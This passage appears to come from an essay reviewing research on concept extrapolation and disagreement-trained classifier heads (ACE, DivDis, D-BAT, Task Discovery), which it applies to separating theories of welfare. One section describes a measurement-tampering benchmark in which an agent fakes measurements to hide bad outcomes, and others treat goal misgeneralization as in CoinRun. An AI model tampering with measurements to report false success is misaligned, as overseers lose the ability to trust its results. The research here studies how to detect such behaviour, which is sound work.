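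| Dataset | Source examples with one label | Source examples with the other label |
|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | Cluster in one corner | Cluster in the opposite corner |
| Clothes and digits | A top next to a handwritten 0 | Trousers or similar next to a 1 |
| Vehicles and digits | A car next to a 0 | A truck next to a 1 |
| Waterbirds | Land birds on land | Waterbirds on water |
| Celebrity faces | Blond women | Dark-haired men |
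| Sentence pairs | Contradictory pairs with a negation word | Compatible pairs without one |

They then varied the target data so that the two concepts conflicted in 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the examples, and trained each method three times at each rate. Every network had two heads. They ran ACE with a lower bound on the disagreement rate of either 10 per cent (ACE 0.1) or 50 per cent (ACE 0.5).

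Averaged over the six datasets, the results followed the formulas in the previous section. ACE 0.1 beat every other method when the concepts conflicted in 10 per cent of examples, but its accuracy fell as conflicts became more common. ACE 0.5 was best at 50 per cent and above but did poorly below that. DivDis peaked at 50 per cent and D-BAT at 100 per cent. D-BAT's typical score was low at every rate, probably because its first head learned a mixture of the concepts on some datasets.

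Daniels and colleagues conclude that ACE learns rules corresponding to "semantically meaningful human concepts". That is a fair description for these pairs if the researcher sets the method up correctly, including the bound and the balance between the two kinds of conflict. In the celebrity photographs, 98 per cent of the conflicts run in one direction, because dark-haired women are common and blond men are rare. A version of ACE designed for equal numbers of both kinds will treat other people as blond men to make up the difference. Daniels and colleagues therefore used a version that pools the two directions for the three lopsided datasets, and the ordinary version for the three balanced ones. When they swapped the versions, both did worse. Someone looking for an unknown pair of concepts would not know which version to use.

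Daniels and colleagues tuned ACE without looking at any target labels, and its total loss on held-out data tracked its test accuracy almost perfectly. A researcher without the true labels could therefore still use the loss to tell a good training run from a bad one, at least when there are two concepts to find.

### What a score of 72.9 per cent means

The most informative figures come from the original version of Waterbirds, in which bird type and background are strongly but not perfectly correlated. Of its 4,795 training photographs, 240 show a bird against a background that doesn't match its type. Daniels and colleagues trained both heads on the bird labels alone, then measured how well one head identified the bird and the other identified the background.

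| Method | Bird (%) | Background (%) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE 0.5 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 183.5 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 163.9 |
| ACE 0.1 | 88.9 | 74.0 | 162.9 |
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 147.8 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 128.9 |

DivDis's second head scored 72.9 per cent on background, but it is hardly a background classifier. Bird and background agree in about half of the test photographs, and any head that has learned the source labels gets those right, so it scores 50 points without distinguishing the two concepts. DivDis's second head got only 22.9 of the remaining 50 points. When bird and background conflicted, its answer matched the background about 46 per cent of the time and the bird about 54 per cent. (If it also made mistakes on 5 per cent of the photographs where they agree, the first figure rises to 51 per cent.) By the same calculation, ACE 0.5 matched the background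 in about 81 per cent of the conflicting photographs.

The sum of the two heads' scores also helps show whether the heads differ. When the two concepts conflict in a photograph, a head's answer can match only one of them, so two identical heads can score at most 150 in total. Ordinary training scored 147.8, which suggests that its two heads were nearly identical. DivDis scored 14 points above that maximum and ACE 0.5 scored 33 above it. So DivDis did separate its heads, but its second head moved only part of the way towards classifying by background.

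The network could recognize backgrounds. When Daniels and colleagues gave the second head background labels, DivDis's background score rose to 92.4 per cent. With bird labels only, a pure background head would misclassify the 240 photographs in which the bird and background don't match, so training on the source data penalized such a head. Even so, DivDis should have been close to its best, since the disagreement rate matched the one it assumes. D-BAT gained even more from the extra labels. Its bird score rose from 60.2 to 89.6 per cent, probably because its first head learned a cleaner version of the background for the second to disagree with.

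Overall accuracy would be still more misleading for the life stories. The pleasure and desire readings differ on 20 per cent of the 1,000 stories. A head that got every agreed story right and guessed at random on the rest would score about 90 per cent as either a "pleasure head" or a "desire head", and only its score on the conflicting stories would show that it was neither.

### Smiles and the word "HAPPY"

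The benchmark closest to welfare is HappyFaces. Aligned AI, where Armstrong and Gorman worked on ACE, introduced it in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Each image shows a face with a word written across it. In the labelled images, smiling faces always have the word "HAPPY" and unsmiling faces always have the word "SAD". The unlabelled images include all four combinations. Contestants must produce one classifier for the expression and one for the word, without using any information about which combination an unlabelled image shows.

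The benchmark rewards methods that need few conflicting images. One measure is the lowest percentage of conflicting images in the unlabelled data at which both classifiers exceed 90 per cent accuracy. The other is average performance as that percentage varies from 0 to 30, scaled so that a perfect method gets 1. Aligned AI's method, then unpublished, reached 92.5 per cent accuracy when 10 per cent of the unlabelled images were conflicting, and it averaged 0.903 on the second measure.

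The company warned that the baseline is 75 per cent, because mostly random behaviour can achieve it. The test images are evenly divided among the four combinations, so a classifier that gets the agreeing half right and guesses on the conflicting half will score 75 per cent. If a classifier gets the agreeing half right and scores 92.5 per cent overall, it is right on about 85 per cent of the conflicting images.

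One commenter on the post argued that the task was really clustering. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled images into four groups by appearance and use the labels to identify the "smiling, HAPPY" group and the "unsmiling, SAD" group. The remaining two groups can then be split between the labels in two ways, which give the two classifiers that the benchmark requires. The commenter conceded that this crude version probably wouldn't win, because its first step ignores the labels. The approach also relies on the benchmark's examples falling into four obvious groups, which life stories may not do. The commenter added that poor results from clustering could be a sign that two classifiers were too few.

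Another reader, who wanted to use the benchmark for a hackathon, asked how to stop contestants from cropping the images so that one classifier sees only the word and the other only the face. The answer was to ask them not to cheat, because cropping uses a person's knowledge of what the features are. The first reader replied that a customer buying a safety system would want it to contain such knowledge. The company accepted this and described the benchmark as a toy model of a monitoring tool that would help engineers notice when features they had treated as one stop occurring together.

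The question about cropping also applies to welfare. When a philosopher adds cases about experience machines and grass counters to the target data, this has much the same effect as cropping the images.

HappyFaces also has less to do with happiness than its name suggests. Its two concepts are the shape of a mouth and the spelling of a word, and the word isn't the person's own report of how they feel. Aligned AI described a related test with a coloured bar under each face, red for smiles and blue for frowns, and reported that ACE separated expression from colour, although colour is a far simpler feature. A reader asked how anyone could know that the algorithm had settled on smiles and frowns. The same question applies to any image set in which other features correlate with expression.

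### Tanks and coins

In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated a well-known and probably untrue story about a military classifier that learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks. They trained an image network on pictures of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark days. The network separated the training pictures perfectly by brightness, but failed on new pictures where tanks also appeared in dim light. Their method produced a second classifier from the same labels.

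To find out what the second classifier had learned, the researchers looked at the unlabelled pictures on which it differed most from the first. They write that the two most extreme pictures were enough to show that one classifier went by brightness and the other by tanks. This addresses recognition more directly than a test score does, because a person looks at the disagreement and names it. But the researchers had built the dataset around brightness and tanks, so they knew which two answers to expect. The post gives no accuracy figures, and a reader who asked for technical details was told that a paper would follow.

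Aligned AI also applied ACE to a computer player of CoinRun, a simple platform game. In the training levels the coin is always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same rewards. In the new levels the coin can be anywhere. ACE produced two candidate goals and showed a person one high-scoring picture for each, and one answer was enough to choose between them. An ordinarily trained player did only slightly better than a baseline that alternately walks and jumps to the right. A cautious player that pursued both goals beat the baseline by twice as much, and the player that received the person's answer beat it by more than four times as much. The experiment suggests that the approach can extend from labels to goals, although the designers of the levels had again chosen the two goals.

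### The DivDis results of 2022

Lee and colleagues had already adapted several of these datasets to make the correlation complete. Their results are now mainly of historical interest, partly because they judged only the best head. They reported its *worst-group accuracy*, its lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations. On Waterbirds this was 82.4 per cent for DivDis and 7.0 per cent for ordinary training, whose single classifier had evidently learned the scenery. Training two separate networks and keeping the better one achieved only 36.0 per cent, so most of DivDis's improvement came from training the heads to disagree. The later background scores are valuable because these results show only that one head matched the intended concept, not what the other had learned.

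One DivDis experiment used a label that expresses a value judgment, with celebrity photographs in which the people marked "attractive" were always smiling and the others never were. DivDis's best head reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.5 per cent for attractiveness, against 41.1 per cent for ordinary training and 61.3 per cent for an older method designed for incomplete correlations. For a purely physical pair, whether the mouth was slightly open and whether the person wore lipstick, it reached 85.6 per cent. Attractiveness may simply be hard to predict, since people disagree about it. If so, "going well" would probably be hard to predict too.

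### The choice of network

Benoit and colleagues reran DivDis and D-BAT with ten combinations of network design and *pretraining*, which is training on other data before training on the task. They used the fully correlated version of Waterbirds, and also Office-Home, a set of pictures of 65 kinds of household and office items. For Office-Home, they trained on product photographs and clip art and tested on everyday photographs. Four of the ten combinations show how much the choice of combination matters.

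| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds: DivDis | Waterbirds: D-BAT | Office-Home: DivDis | Office-Home: D-BAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, none | 25.0 | 15.0 | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| ResNet50, on labelled photographs | 70.5 | 67.7 | 55.9 | 58.2 |
| ResNet50, on unlabelled photographs (MoCo-v2) | 49.4 | 36.1 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Vision transformer, on labelled photographs | 22.7 | 57.2 | 70.7 | 79.2 |

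The Waterbirds columns give worst-group accuracy and the Office-Home columns average accuracy, both in per cent. DivDis's best Waterbirds score is lower than Lee and colleagues reported, but the rerun used a different copy of the dataset and did not randomly alter the training images as they had. The second-best network scored between 10 and 20 points lower than the best. The vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, was the best choice for Office-Home and one of the worst for DivDis on Waterbirds. A network's accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs used for the pretraining, did not predict whether it would do well.

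The best network also depends on the unlabelled target data. Benoit and colleagues kept the source labels fixed and ran D-BAT with two kinds of target data, using rules found by machine search as rivals to the human concept. A simple network scored 89.2 per cent with the first kind and 55.4 per cent with the second, while a ResNet18, a more elaborate design, scored 56.7 and 77.0 per cent. On real photographs, the choice of target data sometimes mattered much less. With celebrity faces, D-BAT's average accuracy was 84.6 per cent when hair colour and gender always conflicted and 82.8 per cent when they conflicted half the time.

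Pretraining made an even larger difference to whether a head matched a human concept. Benoit and colleagues measured this alongside a head's *agreement score*. They trained two new networks separately on the labels that the head had assigned, and the score is the share of new examples on which the two networks give the same answer. A high score means that the head follows a regular pattern that other networks of the same design can learn. On Waterbirds, DivDis heads scored 0.91 without pretraining and 0.86 with it, while randomly assigned target labels scored 0.55. But the best head's worst-group accuracy at recognizing birds was 28.9 per cent without pretraining and 81.3 per cent with it.

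So the heads from the network without pretraining had learned something regular, but not a reliable way to recognize birds. One of them may have followed the scenery, which is also a human concept. But DivDis penalizes the heads if both do this, so the other head probably followed a pattern that was neither bird nor scenery. These experiments can therefore produce a stable, learnable rule that matches neither concept the experimenters had in mind.

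### Three theories need three heads

All of Daniels and colleagues' experiments used networks with two heads. Giving pleasure, satisfied desire and objective goods a head each would take three, which can disagree in six patterns instead of two. The experiments don't show how well ACE would handle three readings of welfare.

More heads don't make up for an unsuitable network. Benoit and colleagues took the second-best network for each method and increased the number of heads from two to five. On Waterbirds, the best DivDis head scored 49.4 per cent with two heads and 48.4 per cent with five. D-BAT stayed at 57.1 per cent, because each head it added was worse than the second. DivDis did worse still with 64 heads, where its loss averages over 2,016 pairs of heads. Benoit and colleagues suspect that training can't reduce this average effectively with more than about eight heads. These tests had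 one intended concept and measured whether extra heads would come closer to it, so they give little evidence about what happens when there are more than two concepts to find.

Lee and colleagues tried this on pictures that combine images of a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and an object such as a car. All four predict the label in the source data and vary independently in the target data. For each concept, they reported the accuracy of the head that matched it best. Guessing gives 50 per cent, and the last column is their estimate of the highest achievable score.

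| Concept | Two heads (%) | Four heads (%) | Upper bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 98.1 | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| House number | 66.5 | 75.1 | 89.7 |
| Clothing | 62.5 | 66.1 | 77.4 |
| Object | 51.5 | 53.4 | 68.7 |

Four heads did better than two on every concept, and Lee and colleagues stress that the number of heads should equal the number of concepts. But the heads clearly recovered only the digit, and the head that best matched the object was barely better than chance.

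With two heads, one head follows the digit 98 per cent of the time. It can't do much better than chance on the other three concepts, because they vary independently of the digit, so the 66.5 per cent for house numbers and the 62.5 per cent for clothing must both come from the second head. That head either blended the two concepts or leaned towards one in some training runs and the other in others. Neither would be the kind of match needed for welfare. If enjoyment is easier to detect in a life story than satisfied desire or objective goods, a network with three heads might well produce one head that tracks enjoyment well and two that blend concepts.

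### From known concepts to unknown splits

Experiments with built-in concepts measure how often a method recovers a distinction that people recognize when the data contain one. They do not measure how often a disagreement between heads turns out to be such a distinction. Similarly, if a metal detector finds ninety of a hundred buried coins, that is good evidence that it can find coins, but someone who hears a beep on a beach needs to know what share of beeps come from coins rather than bottle tops.

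The experiments are also easier than a search for theories of welfare would be. Daniels and colleagues chose pairs of "clear human concepts" and made sure that the target data contained conflicts between them. They named one head the bird head and the other the background head by comparing both with the true labels. A researcher with unlabelled life stories could not do this. She could name each head after whichever of the three theories of welfare it came closest to, but then even a head that classified the stories by their vocabulary would be named after a theory.

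Such a head would have learned to differ over an unrelated feature, which Daniels and colleagues admit can happen. The risk is greatest when target examples differ from source examples in some general way, as they did in the final experiment, on *measurement tampering*. There, a network has to judge whether an outcome was really good when every measurement indicates success. The measurements are always right in the source data, but in the target data an agent has sometimes tampered with them to hide a bad outcome. The indicators then don't match the facts, much as with Marcus in his machine.

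ACE did well at telling real successes from faked ones. It came within one point of the best existing method on one dataset, and on the other it beat DivDis and the simple baselines but not the best method. Daniels and colleagues helped it by rewarding disagreement in only one direction, because they knew that the agent never tampers after a real success. They warn that the target examples were harder than the source examples throughout, which could lead heads to disagree even where the two concepts agree.

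As a remedy, they suggest penalizing a network for representing source and target examples differently. For life stories, this might stop a head from using length to tell unusual lives from ordinary ones. But it could also remove some of the useful information in the unusual lives, since the stories of Marcus and Colin are meant to differ from the source stories. The penalty also wouldn't help with irrelevant features that vary just as much in both sets. Researchers have to examine the rules networks learn without a planted concept to find out how often heads split over such features.

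## Experiments with no concept built in

To find out how often a split follows something people recognize, researchers can leave out the planted concepts and collect whatever splits networks learn readily. In *Task Discovery*, Atanov, Filatov and colleagues (2022) did this by keeping the network and the photographs fixed and searching for ways of labelling the photographs that the network would learn consistently. Most researchers instead choose what to classify first, then look for a network that does it well.

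The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour pictures in ten categories: airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Any division of the pictures into two groups counted as a labelling, even if it meant nothing to anyone.

### Scoring a labelling without asking what it means

The search relies on the agreement score from the previous section. As a formula, it is

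AS(τ) = average of [ f(x; w<sub>1</sub>) = f(x; w<sub>2</sub>) ]

Here τ is the labelling, w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub> are the weights of two networks trained separately on it, and the bracket is 1 if their answers to picture x match and 0 if they don't. The average is over new pictures and many pairs of networks. Two networks that guessed at random between two equally likely labels would score about 0.5.

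The formula uses no labels for the new pictures, so it measures whether the training labels lead different networks to the same rule, not whether that rule is right. If networks get a share *a* of new pictures right on average, they must agree on at least 2*a* − 1 of them, because they can differ only where at least one of them is wrong. But high agreement doesn't imply high accuracy, since two networks can agree about every new picture and be wrong about all of them.

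To check the score, Atanov and colleagues compared 20 ways of dividing the ten categories into two sets of five with 20 random labellings. The networks learned both kinds of training labels perfectly. On new pictures, networks trained on the category divisions agreed with each other far more often than networks trained on random labels, whose agreement stayed close to 0.5. The random labellings were a fair sample of all possible labellings, so labellings with high scores must be rare.

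When the researchers cut the number of training pictures, the score for random labels went up, possibly because the networks hardly moved from their starting values. So a high score from a small dataset, such as a few hundred life stories, might mean very little.

### Thirty-two labellings that networks learn

The search repeats four steps:

1. A labelling network gives every training picture a provisional label.
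2. Two fresh networks train on those labels for 50 steps.
3. The program compares their answers on pictures they have not yet trained on.
4. It adjusts the labelling network so that the next two fresh networks will agree more.

On its own, this procedure keeps finding much the same labelling, so Atanov and colleagues added a penalty for similar labellings. One shared network turns each picture into a point in a 32-dimensional space, and each labelling is a flat cut through that space. The penalty spreads the points evenly over a sphere, so two cuts at right angles agree on only about half the pictures.

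They took 32 such cuts. On average, any two of the resulting labellings matched on 51 per cent of the photographs, where 50 per cent is the minimum. New networks trained on the full labellings agreed with each other about as much as networks trained on the splits based on human categories. Networks can therefore consistently learn dozens of almost unrelated ways to divide the same set of photographs.

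People can recognize some of these labellings. One has blue pictures of sky or water on one side and orange pictures on the other. But the labellings that look most like colour rules come from a smaller search, in a space of 8 dimensions, and labellings became harder to interpret as the number of dimensions rose to 32 and then 128. The pictures shown are also the ones that the labelling network classified most confidently, so the patterns look cleaner than they would in a random sample. For several labellings, the paper prints six more pictures for readers to label themselves, but it doesn't report how often people guess correctly or what share of the labellings they would recognize.

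Atanov and colleagues also ran the comparison in reverse, searching all the flat cuts through the space for the labelling most similar to each split of the human categories. Most of the human splits had no close match, though the matches improved with more dimensions.

This finding is weaker than it sounds because the "human" splits are strange too. One possible split puts airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer on one side, and dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks on the other. People recognize each category, but nobody has a concept for that grouping. The obvious division, animals against vehicles, can't be a five-against-five split because there are six animals and four vehicles. The search is also designed to find labellings that differ from one another, not to list every labelling with a high score.

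Still, consistency is a poor guide to which splits match human categories. On TinyImageNet, a collection with more varied categories, every discovered labelling scored above 0.8, while the splits built from human categories scored below 0.65. Keeping only the most consistent labellings would have excluded all the human ones. Atanov and colleagues suspect that the human splits were hard to learn because they often put closely related categories on opposite sides.

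Even labellings found without a search can score high. One way to make them is to sort the pictures by the output of an untrained network with random weights and cut the list in half. Networks trained on the resulting labels have an agreement score of about 0.85, the same as for human splits on CIFAR-10. The untrained network has learned nothing about animals, vehicles or anything else, so a score of 0.85 is no evidence that a labelling follows a concept. Drawing random networks is a slow way to find varied labellings, though, because labellings from different random networks match on 68 per cent of pictures on average.

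### One green pixel

Atanov and colleagues wrote by hand the clearest example of a learnable rule that people would miss. They chose one pixel position and labelled a picture 1 if the green intensity there was above a threshold that split the pictures evenly, and 0 otherwise. Networks trained on these labels had an agreement score of about 0.98 and labelled 96 per cent of new pictures correctly.

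The classifiers had learned the rule. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers replaced every pixel except the chosen one with random noise, but it fell to 50 per cent when they randomized only the chosen pixel. Yet someone looking through the two piles of photographs would see no difference between them.

This rule meets part of the standard for a match. It holds on new cases and across training runs, and someone who knew it could predict the network's answers with a program that measures colours. But people don't interpret the photographs this way, and nobody would arrive at the rule by looking at examples. Flipping the photographs from left to right would probably expose it, because the chosen position would show a different part of the scene, while a flipped horse is still a horse. A similar rule for life stories would be "going well if the twentieth word has more than five letters",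 which could be exposed by rewording the stories.

Checking whether the networks still agree on very unusual data would not help identify distinctions that people recognize. Atanov and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and compared their answers on textures, flowers, satellite images and pure noise. For two of the three network designs, agreement on the discovered labellings stayed almost the same across these datasets. Agreement on the human splits varied much more, since a photograph of cloth contains no animals or vehicles to classify. Heads that stay consistent on stories far from ordinary life may therefore be using something simpler than a concept of welfare.

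Some patterns that people can't see do predict human categories, unlike the green pixel, which has nothing to do with what a picture shows. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed this in 2019 in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. An adversarial example is a picture altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network misclassify it, for example by calling a cat a dog. The researchers altered photographs in this way, labeled each one with the network's wrong answer, and trained a new network on them. Almost every training label looked wrong to a person, yet the new network classified ordinary photographs far better than chance.

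*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* concluded that the invisible changes contained patterns that really do accompany dogs in ordinary photographs. It called these *non-robust features*, meaning features that help predict the label but that an imperceptible change can reverse. This matters for welfare because a head could fit the labels "going well" and "going badly" using patterns of wording that no reader would notice, and still give plausible answers about ordinary lives.

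Training can discourage some of these rules. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) train several networks on the same labels and push each to respond to different changes in a picture. They also penalise responses to changes that are rare in natural photographs, such as a change in one isolated pixel. This should discourage the green pixel rule, since neighbouring pixels usually change together. But it might not discourage a rule about whether one corner of the picture is greenish, which would be hardly more meaningful. Even with the penalty, Teney and colleagues describe what their networks learn as "possibly incomprehensible to humans".

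### When a discovered rule competes with a human one

A meaningless rule does no harm if the labels contradict it, but it can when it fits all the source data. Atanov and colleagues created this situation with what they call *adversarial splits*. They took a split of the human categories and a discovered labelling, trained networks on the pictures where the two agree, and tested them on the pictures where the two conflict. The design resembles the fully correlated version of Waterbirds, with a machine-found rule in place of the scenery. The researchers chose which pictures went into each set but did not change any pictures or labels.

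According to Benoit and colleagues' summary of the results, accuracy with two groups of categories fell from about 80 per cent on a random split to 20 per cent on an adversarial one. Every test picture was a conflict, so the networks must have followed the discovered rule about 80 per cent of the time.

The effect also appeared with all ten categories. The discovered labelling has only two values, so the categories were split into two groups of five. In the training set, one value always went with the first group and the other value with the second. The test set reversed this pairing. Two more experiments used labellings from untrained random networks as the rival rule.

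| Task | Random split (%) | Adversarial split (%) | Source of the rival rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ten categories | 78 | 41 | Search |
| ImageNet | 59 | 29 | Untrained network |
| Blond hair in celebrity faces | 94 | 42 | Untrained network |

To see which rule networks follow, Atanov and colleagues paired each of 10 discovered labellings with each of 4 human splits. When one rule's agreement score was clearly higher, the networks mostly followed that rule. They describe this as an observation that theory has yet to explain.

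When the two scores were close, the networks followed neither rule and matched each about 50 per cent of the time. Separately trained networks still gave mostly the same answers, so they were not guessing but had learned some third rule that also fitted all the training labels. The diagonal in the section on mathematics behaves in the same way, but the disagreement term produces it there, while ordinary training was enough here. If networks find pleasure and satisfied desire about equally easy to learn, training on the life stories could similarly lead them to a rule that partly matches both.

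### Why the second head depends on the network

On Waterbirds, the heads' labels followed regular patterns that other networks could learn. Benoit and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10. They made a human split coincide with a discovered labelling in the source data and made the two independent in the target data. They then trained a ResNet18 without pretraining, using DivDis and D-BAT, and measured the agreement score of the heads' labels.

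| Labelling | Agreement score | Accuracy on the human split (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human split | 0.83 | 100 |
| Correct source labels, random target labels | 0.63 | 50 |
| D-BAT head | 0.82 | 60.1 |
| DivDis head | 0.81 | 57.3 |

The heads' labels are about as easy for a network to learn as the human split, but they match that split little better than chance. With two other designs, a plain multilayer network and a vision transformer, the heads' labels were easier to learn, scoring between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.80 and 0.76 for the human split. So the vast number of arbitrary labellings is less of a worry in practice than the counting arguments would lead one to expect.

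Which rules are easy to learn depends on the network. Atanov and colleagues compared the agreement scores of a ResNet-18 and a plain multilayer network. On human splits alone, the scores had a correlation of 0.8. When the comparison included labellings discovered with the ResNet-18, the correlation dropped to 0.17. Many discovered labellings are therefore specific to one kind of network. Retraining with a different design is a simple way to catch some meaningless splits, although a rule that passes may just be easy for both designs.

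Benoit and colleagues used this difference to build the experiment with machine-found rivals mentioned in the previous section. They chose one discovered labelling that the plain network learned more consistently than the ResNet18 did, and another that the ResNet18 learned more consistently. Both labellings were easier to learn than the human split. The source data were about 12,000 pictures on which the human split and both discovered labellings agreed. They prepared two sets of about 24,000 target pictures and trained D-BAT with each network on each set. The figures measure how well D-BAT recovered the human split.

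| Target data | Plain network (%) | ResNet18 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human split always opposes the plain network's favoured rule | 89.2 | 56.7 |
| Human split always opposes the ResNet18's favoured rule | 55.4 | 77.0 |

In each set, the human split was independent of the other network's favoured rule. D-BAT's first head learns its own network's favoured rule. As in the square, the second head therefore recovers the human split only if that split always opposes that rule.

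A vision transformer and a ResNet18 showed a weaker version of the same reversal. With target data that suited the transformer, the transformer scored 76.4 per cent and the ResNet18 scored 58.1, but with the other target data the transformer scored 68.1 and the ResNet18 scored 79.0. When Benoit and colleagues gradually changed the target data from one set to the other, the advantage also shifted gradually between the two designs.

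They built these data to produce the reversal and tested only D-BAT, so the experiment doesn't show how often the reversal would happen by accident. But it shows that a head can match a human rule merely because that rule is the opposite of a machine-found one in the target data. A researcher who found a "pleasure head" in the life stories would need to repeat the training with another network and another set of unusual lives before concluding that the head had learned to detect pleasure because of the labels.

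### Pretraining and larger networks

The labellings discussed so far come mostly from small networks trained from scratch. Pretraining changes which labellings turn up. Atanov and colleagues repeated their search with a labelling network that received its input from a network pretrained with SimCLR. This method uses no category labels. It trains a network to represent two altered copies of a photograph similarly. The copies may have different crops and shifted colours, for example, so the network learns to give colour little weight.

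With SimCLR pretraining, the discovered labellings depended less on colour and more on objects. One grouped vehicles together across different backgrounds. The labellings also included noticeably closer matches to the human splits. The networks that measured agreement still trained from scratch on the raw pictures, so the new labellings were just as learnable without SimCLR. Pretraining changed which of the many learnable labellings the search found.

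The resemblance to human categories came partly from people's decision that a change of colour leaves a picture's identity intact and a change of object doesn't. Atanov and colleagues point out that this choice depends on what the researcher hopes to find, and that rotating the pictures would be a mistake for someone interested in viewpoint. For life stories, a researcher would have to decide which rewordings leave a life equally good. Exchanging "wanted" for "longed" is safe enough. But a philosopher might object to treating "he believed his friends loved him" and "his friends loved him" as two versions of one story, because that would build hedonism into the pretraining.

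Ordinary pretraining on labelled photographs also helps, as the Waterbirds results showed. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) scaled up disagreement training. They started with a vision transformer already trained on a very large collection of photographs and retrained only its last two layers on the 1.28 million pictures in ImageNet. They made the classifiers disagree about training pictures that were hard to classify, rather than about separate target data.

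They then listed the five pictures that their classifiers disagreed on most in a collection of drawings, cartoons and other renderings. The competing labels were cowboy hat and comic book, sea lion and otter, scuba diver and jellyfish, great shark and killer whale, and two similar breeds of dog. People would find most of these disagreements easy to understand. Rubinstein and colleagues note that "comic book" is a fair label for the style of the cowboy hat picture.

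Five examples don't support strong conclusions. The classifiers can output only the names of ImageNet categories, so any disagreement between them will sound like one people might have, even if its cause is a texture that nobody would notice. Heads that output only "well" or "badly" don't provide category names that hint at what a disagreement is about. A reasonable disagreement about one picture also doesn't show that either classifier follows a general rule, such as always classifying by style.

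The same experiments show that disagreement can easily go too far. In one setting, five classifiers gave an average of 1.36 different answers per ordinary ImageNet picture and 4.68 per picture from a wildlife collection that shares none of ImageNet's categories, which is roughly the desired pattern. In another setting, they gave five different answers to practically every picture, including the ordinary ones. At most one of five different answers can be right, so those classifiers had largely stopped fitting the labels.

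A larger network may still lack the concepts needed for a distinction that people make. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) studied this in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, using two networks trained on ImageNet. They compared familiar categories (cats, dogs and cars) with two that ImageNet doesn't include: microscope images and rangoli, a South Asian art form that uses geometric and floral patterns. People easily recognize both as categories. The networks' internal responses varied far more across rangoli than across cats. Their five most common answers covered 89 to 99 per cent of the pictures in the familiar categories, but only 37 to 63 per cent in the unfamiliar ones.

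They also tested whether two language models, GPT-OSS-20B and the older and much smaller BERT-large, separate hateful tweets from other tweets. This distinction is closer to welfare because people disagree about where to draw the line. For each pair of categories, they divided the typical distance between sentences from different categories by the typical distance between sentences in the same category, so a ratio of 1 means no separation. The ratio for hateful and other tweets was 1.01 in both models, compared with 1.41 and 1.49 in the two models for sentences about computer science and lines from Shakespeare.

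Ponde and colleagues used only 100 examples per category in most tests and call their findings "indicative rather than conclusive". They measured representations and did not search for splits or train heads to disagree. Their comparison between texts is also not entirely fair, because computer science and Shakespeare differ in subject and vocabulary, while all the tweets concerned one American election. Some of the difference in ratios must therefore come from subject matter. Like the tweets, life stories can share subject matter, since a good life and a bad one can both involve a farm, a brother and a hospital. A classifier can still learn a distinction that barely affects the average distance between texts, but a head trained to disagree may find many larger differences to use first.

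## Ways of finding out what a head has learned

Training on the life stories gives a researcher three heads and their answers, but no explanation of those answers. Suppose the second head classifies Colin, Dee and the old doctor as going well and Marcus, Ruth and Pavel as going badly. The desire reading gives the same six verdicts, so the head may have learned desire satisfaction, but a head that responds to the word "wanted" would also give them. The methods for telling such heads apart differ in what they need and in how much a good result proves.

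### Reading the disagreements

The simplest method needs only the heads' predictions. The researcher sorts the target stories by how much two heads' predictions differ and reads the stories with the largest differences. Leask and colleagues needed only two pictures to tell their tank rule from their brightness rule, but they already knew which two rules to expect.

With life stories, the top two might be Colin's and Marcus's. Colin gets what he wants and Marcus doesn't. But Colin's story also takes place outdoors, mentions an aching back and contains the word "wanted", while Marcus's has doctors, a machine and forty years of delight. A researcher who hopes to find theories of welfare will probably notice the satisfied desire first. Reading thirty stories instead of two rules out accidental differences, such as the outdoor setting, but not differences that hold across the whole set. So reading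 the disagreement set gives the researcher a guess, which still needs a test.

### Picking a head with a few labels

Lee and colleagues choose the head by having a person label a few examples on which the heads disagree, rather than by guessing. On fully correlated data, their method, DivDis, did better with 4 labels than two methods that used 128 labels to retrain a network.

They also prove how many labels are enough if a person labels target examples chosen at random. The best head will win with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of labels is

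m = 2 (ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ<sup>2</sup>

where N is the number of heads and Δ is the gap between the error rates of the best head and the second best. Suppose three heads follow the three readings perfectly and the person judges by satisfied desire. The desire head then makes no errors and each of the others is wrong about 20 per cent of the pile, so for 95 per cent certainty the formula gives 240 labels. If she labels only stories from the disagreement set, the gap rises to two thirds and the number falls to 22. The formula also allows for the worst case. With perfect heads, four random stories from the disagreement set would identify the desire head about 97.5 per cent of the time.

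Lee and colleagues rank examples by the total distance between the heads' predictions, which could waste these labels when there are more than two heads. If three heads are all certain, every disputed story splits them two against one, so all 300 have the same total. Any small differences in confidence then decide the order, and the top 16 could all be stories like Marcus's. Labels for those would eliminate the pleasure head but leave the desire and objective-goods heads tied. Labeling a few stories from each of the six patterns would be safer.

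A head can be chosen this way without anyone understanding what it has learned. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues trained two heads to find collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Many of the patients with the condition already had a chest drain, so a classifier could learn to spot the drain instead of the disease. Lee and colleagues measured the chance that a classifier would rank a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. For patients without a drain, this chance rose from 0.717 with ordinary training to 0.737 with the chosen DivDis head. For patients with a drain, it hardly changed, from 0.904 to 0.902.

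Lee and colleagues conclude that the chosen head relies more on the lung. That may be right, but the head still does far better when there is a drain. It may still use the drain, or patients who need drains may have more conspicuous disease. Using the labels to choose a head gave a slightly better one but didn't show whether it still uses the drain. Similarly, a person who picks the second head from the life stories can't tell from that choice whether it still uses the word "wanted".

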